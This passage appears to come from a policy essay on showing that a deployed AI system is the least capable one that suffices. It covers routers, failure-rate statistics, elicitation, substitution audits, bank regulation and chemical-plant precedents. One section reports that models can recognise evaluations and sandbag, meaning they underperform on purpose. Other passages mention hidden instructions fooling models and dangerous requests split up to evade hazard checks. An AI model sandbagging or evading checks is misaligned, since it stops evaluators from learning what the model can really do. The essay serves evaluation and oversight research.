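A router must learn which models suffice from examples of their successes and failures. Labeling whether each of $M$ models succeeds on each of $N$ old requests takes $N \times M$ model runs. If the labeling costs $C_0$ and the router then saves $\Delta c$ per request without losing quality, the savings cover that cost after $C_0/\Delta c$ requests.

In the invented cascade, labeling 1,000 old messages by running both models on them uses 21,000 units. The cascade then saves 13 units per message compared with always using the large model, so it recovers the units spent on labeling after about 1,600 messages, provided the large model alone would be no more accurate.

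Real routers can take much longer. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculated this break-even point on four benchmarks. Among routers trained on complete labels, the quickest broke even after 11,500 requests on LLMRouterBench, 326,400 on RouterBench and 11.6 million on MixInstruct. A firm that handles 500 requests a day would need almost two years to reach the RouterBench figure. Some routers never broke even, because they couldn't match the best single model or didn't save anything.

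The researchers' own router, which runs only some of the models on each old request, used 33 to 41% of the labels and took 5,300, 42,600 and 1.23 million requests on the same three benchmarks. Their calculation includes the cost of running the models but leaves out the cost of training the router and any staff time spent marking answers. Whenever the firm adds a newly released model, it needs at least some new labels to learn which requests that model would suffice for.

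### Sufficiency for each request

Unlike the approaches based on a single model, routing gives a firm a practical way to estimate which models suffice for a given request. But it works only if someone can score the answers. The mail firm can do this because its staff have already sorted thousands of messages. A complaint has no single right reply, so a router for drafting replies would have to learn from somebody's judgement of quality. In three of the ten tests that Li and colleagues used for leading models, another language model judged the answers, and a router trained on such scores will repeat the judge's mistakes.

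A cascade also needs a way to recognise bad answers while it is running. This is fairly easy for code that comes with automatic tests, but a checker for legal advice may need to be nearly as capable as the strong model.

Limits on cost and computing capacity cause another problem when many hard requests arrive together. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues found that choosing a model for each request separately let costs swing widely between batches. They instead assigned models to a whole batch at once, within fixed limits on spending and capacity. When they deliberately grouped hard requests together, this was up to 24% more accurate than routing each request separately. But whether a message gets the strong model then depends on what else arrives with it. The router might send a legal threat to the strong model on a quiet morning and to the weak one during a rush, so the firm has to test the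 system at its busiest as well as on an average day.

Routing also leaves the large model in the system. In the hypothetical cascade, the large model handles 30% of messages instead of all of them, so it has fewer opportunities to make a harmful mistake. But an intruder may still be able to call it directly, unless the firm allows only the router to call it.

### Difficulty and hazard

The routers above send a request to a stronger model when they predict that it will give a better answer. If a user asks for a working exploit, such a router will probably select the model most likely to write one. The fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 instead sends requests that look dangerous to a weaker model. The two policies therefore conflict when a request is both hard and dangerous.

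The routers that Li and colleagues compared optimise accuracy, or accuracy and cost. Their labels record whether an answer was right but not whether it could cause harm, so predicting difficulty better wouldn't make them safer against misuse. A firm could first check requests for hazard, allow only weak models to answer suspicious ones, and route the rest by difficulty. The protection would then depend on the hazard check, which an attacker could still evade by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests.

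For the mail firm, the difficult messages may also happen to be the hazardous ones. A message with hidden instructions may look unusual, so a cascade may pass it to the strong model. That model may be harder to fool but could do more damage if fooled.

### Difficulty that appears midway

An agent's task can look easy at the start and become hard later. Suppose the mail assistant has to settle a billing dispute in 20 steps, and at step 12 it finds two contracts that contradict each other. A router that saw only the opening request would probably have chosen the small model. If the firm chooses the large model for every task that might become hard, most tasks will go to the large model.

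The firm could instead switch models midway. At the invented cascade's prices, 12 steps by the small model and 8 by the large one cost 172 units, compared with 400 for using the large model throughout. But the small model may have misread an invoice at step 3. If the large model then has to start again, the total rises to 412, more than using it from the start. The large model also can't take back an email that the small model has already sent to the customer.

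The checks that work for single messages are weaker for multi-step tasks, because an intermediate step often has no known right answer. Mistakes that the checks miss also compound from step to step.

There is little evidence on switching models during a task. Lai, Chen and Ye leave routing for multi-step agent work to future research. Li and colleagues tested routers on τ²-Bench, in which agents use tools while talking to a customer, but each router picked one model for the whole task. No router beat GPT-5 alone, which completed 69.5% of the tasks, while picking the best model for each task in hindsight would have completed 93.6%. Until routers can detect problems during a task, a firm can at least require the strong model or a member of staff to review any irreversible step.

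## Can anyone show that no weaker model would do?

Suppose the mail firm chooses a small model and records that it is the least capable model that suffices. An auditor would want evidence that the chosen system suffices, that no weaker system does, that the model lacks dangerous skills the firm doesn't need, and that the system in use today is the one the firm tested. The first two claims come from the rule's definition. The third matters because the rule is meant to limit excess capability, and the fourth matters because test results don't apply to a different system.

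### The chosen system suffices

The firm can test sufficiency by sampling. If the system fails on each message with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, the chance of $n$ messages without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After such a clean run, the firm can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is given by

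$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it explains the earlier figure of about 3,000 clean trials for a bound of 0.1%. The exact calculation by Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 2,995. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models. The system ended with no failures in 604 cases, so with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 0.5%. The researchers limit this claim to cases drawn from the mixture of prompts and models they tested.

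If any failures occur, the firm needs more trials to establish the same bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control software trained in simulation, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

The mail firm's original test did not establish that the model met the firm's 98% standard. The model got 985 of 1,000 messages right, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 2.3%. To establish 98% with 1,000 messages, the firm could allow at most 12 errors. At the observed error rate of 1.5%, it would need about 2,200 messages.

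Comparing two models takes far more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. If the models fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials needed for each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference four times in five. Telling a model that succeeds 99.5% of the time from one that succeeds 99.0% of the time takes about 4,700 trials per model. The numbers rise quickly for rarer failures:

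| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Trials per model to tell it from half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 471,000 |

The firm can reduce these numbers by comparing both models' answers to each message, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. In the best case, where the stronger model fails only on messages that the weaker one also gets wrong, about 1,600 messages would be enough to tell 99.5% from 99.0%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of messages needed. Comparisons are often published without accounting for these limits. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models are not statistically significant.

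### Test cases and real use

The calculations above assume independent trials, but old messages often come in groups. Suppose the firm's 1,000 test messages consist of ten from each of 100 customers, and results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.1. Using a standard correction, Kaur divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ the correlation. The divisor here is 1.9, so the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Neglecting such details seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

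The test cases must also resemble real use, and a larger sample doesn't help if they don't. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a customer's requests were like the first set and 10% like the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be.

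Zhao therefore separates testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system. His example is an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A benchmark full of hard cases may be very good for finding faults but a poor guide to how often the mail firm will encounter one.

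The firm can deliberately test hard cases if it corrects for their true frequency. Suppose 1% of messages are hard, and the firm tests 500 hard and 500 routine ones. If the model fails on 10% of the hard messages and 1% of the routine ones, its failure rate in the test is 5.5%, but its expected rate in use is $0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 1\%$, or about 1.1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to failure rates near 1 in 100,000, where plain sampling would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. In the paper's tests, failures were strongly concentrated on a small subset of inputs, so a tester who identifies that subset can measure the failure rate with fewer trials. This requires a good guess about which inputs cause failures, and enough ordinary cases to catch the failures that nobody predicted.

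### No weaker system suffices

Showing that one weaker system falls short is no harder than showing that the chosen one passes. If a smaller model misfiles 40 of the 1,000 test messages, the firm can be 95% confident that this model, with this prompt and these tools, fails at least 3% of the time. But the minimality claim covers every weaker model with every prompt, set of tools and course of further training. Write $m'$ for a weaker model and $e$ for a way of eliciting its performance. The claim is then

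$$P(m', e) < s \quad \text{for every weaker } m' \text{ and every } e$$

One weaker model that passes with some setup would refute the claim that no weaker model would do, but no finite set of tests can prove the claim, because there is always another prompt to try. Even a modest search requires millions of answers. Testing 30 weaker models with 20 prompts and five sets of tools, both with and without fine-tuning, makes 6,000 combinations, and sending 1,000 messages to each would produce six million answers.

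A firm could shorten the search by testing only the next model down and assuming that anything weaker would do worse. That assumption is fairly reasonable within one model family, such as Qwen3, but not across families.

A wide search can also produce false counterexamples. If each of 50 inadequate combinations had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 92%. Anyone who finds a weaker system that seems to suffice should therefore test it again on fresh messages.

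#### How much better elicitation can help

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the most striking measured gain, though the result is now old. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The engineering translator described above improved in a similar way. Its models got 51% of the 604 cases right on the first try. They got all of them right once software checked each answer and returned the errors for correction, a method that works only where software can recognise an error.

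Changing only the prompt can also help, though less predictably. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports that a standard set of instructions for structuring the answer raised GPT-4o's score on a test of factual accuracy from 73.5% to 85.3%, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which went from 74.3% to 74.0%. Without the instructions, the two models scored about the same. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 93% with the best prompt, 7 points more than with a plain one and the same as the larger GPT-4o with a slightly simpler structured prompt. Both studies used only 100 problems for these comparisons, so the smaller differences could be noise. Zhao also cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

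*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures the gain from each post-training technique as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey predates today's models, which may need less help to perform well, but it shows how an inexpensive adjustment could let a weaker model match a stronger one.

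Elicitation doesn't always work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of successful research, tried several prompts, and built a separate fact-checking pipeline. None of these did better than asking the model directly. A serious attempt that fails is some evidence that the weaker model can't do the job, but it is hard to know when to stop trying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that there will always be some way left to improve a model's performance.

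#### The incentive to stop early

A firm that already wants the stronger model can give up on the weaker one very early. Its engineers might spend three weeks refining prompts for the stronger model and an afternoon on the weaker one, then truthfully report that the weaker one failed. An outsider who saw only the two scores couldn't tell how much effort went into each.

The evidence that firms do this is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, describes companies facing trade-offs between releasing quickly and reducing risk, and notes the argument that AI developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment. This evidence concerns developers more than their customers. Customers also have a reason to try hard with the weaker model, since it usually costs less to run. I expect the problem to be worst where that reason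 is missing, such as when the firm has already paid for the strong model or when the strong model's supplier runs the comparison.

### An unneeded capability is absent

One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. The elicitation problem applies here too, and a developer who wants to call a model harmless again gains by not trying very hard to draw out its abilities.

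The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that computer scientists cannot currently give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y", and that a model that passes today's risk evaluations can still be unsafe. The 2026 edition adds that tests are often poor measures of the skills they are meant to measure, and that testing before release can't anticipate every way a model may fail.

Some researchers put more trust in failed tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't certify a system as safe, but it also presents Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. Answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon, so a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be able to give that help.

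How far a failed test should reassure anyone depends on how well the test separates risky models from acceptable ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a testing campaign draws harmful output from a risky model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Kaur shows that each independent campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is risky by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

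Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is as likely to be risky as not. If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one failed campaign lowers the probability that it is risky from 50% to 10%. If $q_0$ is 85%, the same failure lowers it only to 40%. To estimate $q_1$, the tester has to run the campaign on a model known to have the skill. Without that result, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the model is harmless or because the tester is incompetent. Kaur calls this test a positive control and says that developers routinely build models known to have the skill but almost never report the result.

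#### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one kind, the inability argument, which holds that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Because elicitation is imperfect, the argument requires a large margin of safety. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can barely keep to a subject for a page, so no plausible scaffold would make it dangerous. But a scaffold might make a model that only just fails the test dangerous, since one scaffold raised a success rate from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

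Inability arguments therefore work best for weak models, which helps a firm that has chosen one, and work badly for strong models. *Safety Cases* rates their scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. The argument is strongest for the mail firm's ten-label classifier, and needs no testing there, because the classifier can't produce text.

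A more limited argument may be enough when the concern is misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle show that a model adds no risk if they can draw out its abilities better than any likely attacker, for example because they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model. Testers lose this advantage if the weights leak. The argument also doesn't cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

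#### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes the model performs as well as it can, or at least behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some frontier systems have shown they can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response. The 2026 safety report says experiments have also produced sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could.

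Adding more test questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 20% of the models that have a dangerous skill would hide it throughout any test, and the test is otherwise perfect. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it, and the model shows no sign of it during the test, the probability that it has the skill is still about 17%, however many tasks the test has. Kaur makes the general point that a model's answers are not independent evidence if one decision by the model governs all of them.

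Fine-tuning a model on examples of the skill may reveal what it can do even if it deliberately underperforms on tests. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws, but not for skills that people lack. For the small models a mail firm might buy, deliberate underperformance is probably a minor concern compared with careless testing.

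### The system in use is the one tested

A firm that runs open weights on its own computers can easily check that they are the weights it tested. It computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and compares it with the tested file's checksum. It must also keep the prompt, software and settings the same.

Most firms instead send requests to a provider and get text back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a provider could secretly serve something cheaper than the model it advertises. The provider might use a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, or use another model for only some requests. It might also recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model.

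Measuring accuracy is a poor way to catch a provider substituting a weaker model for some messages. Suppose the advertised model gets 99% of messages right, and the provider sends 5% of them to a substitute that gets 90% right. The overall rate falls only to 98.55%, and the firm would need more than 9,000 trials before the change and as many after it to detect the difference reliably.

Some tests compare the answers themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that needs only one answer from the provider for each prompt. The auditor ranks that answer among answers from an authentic copy of the model. If the provider is honest, its answers should fall evenly across the ranks. The prompts can be ordinary requests, so the provider has trouble telling the audit from normal use. The researchers tried the test on quantised, fine-tuned and fully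 replaced models, and on three public services.

Honest providers also change how a model answers, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how randomly it picks words, which makes substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the difference that such settings shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. The company reports that its method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and limits false alarms. Both methods compare the provider's answers with what the genuine model would produce, so they are easiest to apply to open models. For a closed model, an outsider would need a trusted reference that only the developer can supply.

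A provider can also change a system without intending to deceive. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. New weights, system prompts, filters, search tools or routing rules can each make earlier test results out of date. An update might make the chosen system insufficient or give it a skill it lacked.

The firm can notice such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of messages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a careful version of this method. It compares answers to the same questions before and after a change, sets in advance how large a difference matters, and compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure how much answers vary by chance.

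### Bounded evidence in other fields

Engineers in other fields don't prove that their products will never fail, and it would be unreasonable to ask more of a mail assistant than of a nuclear reactor. According to the 2025 safety report, some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probabilities of certain accidents and keep them below set thresholds. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to submit safety cases. Kaur draws a comparison with medicine, where failures such as thalidomide led regulators to demand trials large enough to support their conclusions.

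This reply makes the sufficiency claim defensible. Zhao gives an example of what an acceptable claim might look like for a customer-support system. The operator accepts a named version for billing disputes only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The claim also specifies the customers it covers and how long it remains valid. The threshold is hypothetical, and 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet it.

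An audit can also put a limit on how often a provider substitutes a different model for the one it claims to serve. If auditors could always recognise a substituted model's answer, 300 genuine answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the provider substitutes less than 1% of the time. In practice auditors make mistakes, so they need more answers, and the result holds only until the next update.

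For missing capabilities, the reply supports only the narrower claim that testers with a stated budget could not get this model to show a skill, using methods that succeed on a model known to have it. That is useful evidence against misuse by people with similar resources, but it is much weaker than the evidence a nuclear regulator receives. The 2026 safety report says that researchers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds.

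These fields offer the least help with the minimality claim, because their practitioners seldom have to show anything like it. An aviation regulator checks whether an aircraft is safe enough, but doesn't require proof that no simpler aircraft could fly the route. The closest parallel may be the search for a drug's lowest effective dose. But researchers can test several doses of one drug along a single scale. Models have no such scale, and a new prompt can change what a weak model achieves.

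The firm can instead make the smaller claim that, on a given date, none of the weaker systems on a list met its standard after a stated amount of work on each. Sampling can support that claim. Someone must still judge whether the list was long enough and whether the engineers really tried.

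## What could a regulator check in practice?

A regulator can require firms to look for a weaker model that would suffice, record what they tried and look again later. An inspector can check whether firms took these steps, which doesn't require proof that no weaker model would suffice.

A bank receives a million customer messages a year. It uses a frontier model to sort them into 40 queues and to answer 400,000 of them. The bank requires at least 98% correct sorting. It also allows serious errors, such as quoting a wrong fee or revealing another customer's details, in at most 0.5% of replies. It tested the frontier model and two weaker ones on 3,000 old messages:

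| Model | Messages sorted wrongly | Replies with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 21 (0.7%) | 8 (0.27%) |
| Mid-sized | 33 (1.1%) | 27 (0.9%) |
| Small | 42 (1.4%) | 90 (3%) |

At 95% confidence, all three models meet the standard for sorting, but only the frontier model meets the standard for replies. The bank tells its regulator that the frontier model is the least capable one that suffices. That claim is plausible for replies, but the bank's own figures show it is false for sorting.

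### Lists of weaker models and capability ceilings

The regulator could publish a fixed list of weaker systems that every bank must test before it uses a frontier model. The list might include a simple classifier trained on the bank's own mail and several general models of different sizes. If banks drew up their own lists, they could include only models that were bound to fail. A common list would also let the regulator compare banks. If nine banks report that a listed model sorts their mail well and a tenth reports that it fails, inspectors could visit the tenth bank first.

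This comparison would expose the bank's false claim about sorting. It couldn't identify a suitable model that isn't on the list, or a better prompt for a listed model. The regulator would also have to update the list at least once a year, because in that time a model several times smaller can come to match a given score.

Capability tiers would be simpler to enforce. The regulator would assign every model to a tier and set a ceiling for each use, say tier 2 for sorting mail and tier 4 for advising customers. An inspector would only have to look up the tier of the bank's model. But the bank could avoid the lower ceiling by describing its whole system as customer advice.

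The regulator would also need a basis for the tiers. Wang and colleagues argue that the only features common to all uses of a general-purpose model are technical ones, such as its size and the computation used to train it. These are easy to measure but are often poor guides to the harm a particular use could do. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators target uses and rely on technical measures sparingly. A ceiling for each use does target uses, but it relies on technical measures more than they advise. It would also let a bank use a tier 2 model where a simple classifier would be enough, and it might force a bank to use a weaker model that is easier to fool with hidden instructions.

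### Test records and spot checks

A regulator could also require a written justification with test records. The bank's file would contain its standard and the date the bank set it, the test messages, the prompts, the results, and the reason for rejecting each weaker model. An inspector could then catch a bank that ran no tests or chose its standard after seeing the results.

Wang and colleagues list three properties that make tests of task-specific systems useful for oversight: a clear target, a defined range of inputs, and results that other evaluators can reproduce. The bank's sorting test has all three because staff had already sorted the old messages into the right queues. The bank's test of replies is weaker because a complaint has no single right reply and graders may disagree about what counts as a serious error.

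The bank could also leave unwelcome results out of a tidy file, for example by omitting the small model. An inspector can guard against this with a spot check, rerunning requests from the bank's logs on a weaker model. Suppose the inspector draws 600 messages at random from last month's log and the small model sorts five of them wrongly. The inspector can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%, so the frontier model was not the least capable option for sorting. The bank can't easily prepare for this check, because it doesn't know which messages the inspector will draw.

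Spot checks work less well for replies. A weaker model would have to make no serious errors in 600 replies to show that it meets the bank's 0.5% limit. A model with a true error rate of half the limit would do so only 22% of the time, so the check would usually fail to identify a sufficient model. Grading the replies at five minutes each would also take 50 hours. In longer conversations, the inspector can fairly test the weaker model only on the first message, because the customer's later messages respond to what the frontier model wrote.

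### Challenges from outsiders and regular reviews

The regulator could also give outsiders the right to submit a counterexample, meaning a weaker system that meets the bank's standard. Companies that sell small models would have a commercial reason to search hard, which the bank's own engineers may lack. The bank can't hand over its customers' mail, so it or an independent laboratory would have to run each submission on a private set of test messages. Any system that passed would need a second test on new messages, in case it passed by luck. This right would rarely help find weaker systems for uses that outsiders don't know about, or that are too small to be worth a vendor's time.

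Finally, the regulator could require the bank to review its choice every year and whenever it changes the model or the task. If a suitable mid-sized model came out a month after a review, the bank might use the frontier model for 11 months longer than it needed to. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but each switch to a new model requires new tests and may introduce new errors. Someone must also check the content of the reviews, because the bank could otherwise resubmit last year's review with a new date.

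### Safer alternatives in chemical plants

Chemical safety is the closest precedent, because regulators there have also told firms to look for less hazardous ways to do the same job. Engineers call a process inherently safer if it uses less of a dangerous substance, replaces it with a milder one, runs under milder conditions, or is simpler and so less prone to accidents. For example, some oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride, which is extremely toxic, in a process called alkylation. Others have successfully used sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts instead.

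The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required plants to analyse safer alternatives in 2017. It removed the requirement in 2019 and brought back an extended version in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut the rule back again, describes three duties in the 2024 version:

- Refineries and chemical plants whose processes fall under the strictest of the agency's three safety programmes must evaluate safer alternatives.
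- Plants in a higher-risk group must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. This group covers plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
- Plants in the higher-risk group must put at least one protective measure in place after each analysis.

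An inspector at most of these plants would therefore check only that the analysis exists and covers what it should. At the roughly 662 higher-risk plants, the inspector would also check that the plant has a working safety measure. No plant has to choose the safest option. It can keep the dangerous chemical and build a blast wall, or combine alarms and operating procedures that protect people as well as the wall would. Similarly, the bank could keep the frontier model but restrict its permissions.

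California gives the regulator more say over consumer products. *Material Concerns*, a newsletter from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, explains that once the state lists a product because of a chemical in it, the manufacturer must analyse whether it can reduce, remove or replace the chemical. The state's toxic substances department then chooses a response, from no action to a ban on sales. Under such a system, the bank would do the analysis and the regulator would decide whether the bank could keep the frontier model.

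### What reviews of the chemical rules found

New Jersey has rules similar to the federal ones under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, so the EPA could look for an effect there. In 2019 the EPA compared accident rates in places with such rules, including New Jersey, with the national rate. The rates were no lower, and the agency concluded that a national rule would probably not reduce accidents. In 2022 it looked at New Jersey again and found that the relevant industries had between zero and two accidents a year, which it judged too few to support any conclusion.

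Suppose a state would normally have one accident a year and a new rule halves the risk. Over ten years we would expect five accidents instead of ten, but a state without the rule would have five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. Even a very effective rule could therefore go a decade without clear evidence that it works. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with any harm that is both rare and serious.

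The EPA now argues mainly from cost. It estimates that the three duties cost the higher-risk plants \$208.9 million a year, while accidents at those plants caused an average of \$277.6 million of damage a year between 2014 and 2023. To pay for themselves, the duties would have to prevent about 75% of that damage, and the agency knows of no data suggesting they would prevent even half. It acknowledges that its damage figures omit some harms it couldn't price, so the true threshold is lower.

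The agency also points out that accidents were already falling, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Truthout's *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* reports an advocacy group's count that rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. The two counts cover different years and use different data, so both could be correct. The agency adds that recent data don't show the 2024 requirements working, but this carries little weight because plants don't have to comply with the new duties until May 2027.

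The February 2026 proposal would drop the duties to assess practicability and to put a measure in place. Only newly built processes would need an evaluation, and the agency would deal with existing plants case by case, focusing on those that have had accidents. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September 2026. A final rule would probably be challenged in court. *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that each earlier version led to significant litigation, most of it still pending but dormant.

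### How a refinery differs from a language model

A chemical regulator has a list of dangerous substances with a threshold quantity for each. For example, a refinery falls under the federal rules if it has more than 1,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride in a process, and an inspector can measure that amount. Regulators have no such list for the abilities of a general-purpose model, and no unit for measuring how much of each ability it has.

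A refinery's process is also fixed, but the bank could have its model giving mortgage advice the same day by writing a new instruction. The analysis in the bank's file would then cover only part of what the system does. So an AI regulator would have to tie each analysis to a stated use and require a new analysis when the use changes.

An AI regulator can reasonably require the bank to try a weaker model, because the bank can run 3,000 messages through one in a day or so and check the results. No one could require such a trial from a refinery, since modifying or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit costs between \$50 million and \$900 million. The refinery has to judge an alternative largely on paper.

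Some of the EPA's objections also apply to AI models. The agency warns that replacing a chemical can introduce hazards the analysis missed, and a weaker model may likewise fail in ways the stronger one didn't. It also says that an analysis can give different or even contradictory answers depending on whether the concern is equipment failure, natural disasters, human error or sabotage. Firms that worry about different AI risks also disagree about which model is the least capable.

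The agency also points out that if plants must act on whatever they find practicable, they may avoid considering more expensive options. Similarly, a bank that must adopt any weaker model that passes has a reason to test very few. Spot checks and outside challenges would help, because the bank doesn't control which models other people test.

### Regulating how firms manage risk

All of these measures regulate how the bank makes its choice more than the choice itself. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, defend this general approach for AI. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Nobody can list all the model's uses in advance, so a regulator can't write detailed rules for how to build or use it.

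They see a limited role for performance standards, which set a result that a product must achieve. Such a standard can work when a firm uses a general-purpose model for one narrow job with a measurable outcome. But the regulator has to identify each problem beforehand and be able to test for it. In their example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone, and a standard for taking orders wouldn't cover those answers.

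Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan procedures to control them, document what it does and keep the plan up to date. Government inspectors or outside auditors check the plan and whether the firm follows it. The regulator doesn't need detailed knowledge of every AI tool, and the rules don't go out of date with each new model. Coglianese and Crum say this is arguably the only strategy that can handle AI's varied uses. Their case rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries, not on trials with AI.

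The regulator could reasonably set a performance standard for the bank's sorting task, because its outcome is measurable. The replies cover topics from lost cards to bereavement, so a duty to plan, test and review fits them better.

A firm can comply with a management rule on paper and change nothing. The EPA makes this objection to its own 2024 rule. It calls the practicability assessment an overly burdensome paperwork requirement, costing \$27 million a year, because an assessment protects nobody unless the plant acts on it. This is the judgement of an agency that wants to repeal the duty, not a finding about what plants did. The comparison of accident rates from 2019 is consistent with the objection, but New Jersey's numbers are too small to be conclusive. Coglianese and Crum partly agree with the objection, warning that firms' efforts may slacken if the regulator stops paying attention.

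Paperwork is least likely to be meaningless when an inspector can repeat the work it describes. If the bank knows that someone may rerun its tests on messages it didn't pick, inventing results is risky. The bank can much more easily exaggerate how hard it tried.

### What an inspector could verify at the bank

Suppose the regulator requires a written file, tests of a fixed list of models, spot checks and a yearly review. An inspector could check the bank's claims to different degrees:

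| Claim in the bank's file | What the inspector can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The bank set its standards before testing | Check the dates on the records | Whether it picked standards to suit the model it wanted |
| The frontier model sorts 99.3% of messages correctly | Rerun the saved messages with the saved prompts | Whether next year's mail will be similar |
| Serious errors occur in 0.27% of its replies | Have other people grade a sample | What counts as a serious error |
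| The weaker models fail on replies | Repeat the tests, then spend a set time improving the prompts | Whether a better prompt exists |
| The engineers spent three weeks on each model | Look at the work logs and earlier versions of the prompts | How hard they tried |
| The bank still uses the system it tested | Compare version names, settings and prompts | Whether the provider changed the model without saying so |

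The inspector would find that the small model suffices for sorting, and that neither weaker model on the bank's list suffices for replies with the prompts tried so far. The regulator can act on both findings without deciding whether the frontier model is the least capable sufficient model in existence.

The inspector would learn very little about excess capability from the file. The frontier model can probably write malicious code, and no test in the file could prove that it can't. The inspector could instead ask what the model can access and who else can send it requests. For a bank, those answers may matter more than the choice of model.

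### Costs and staff

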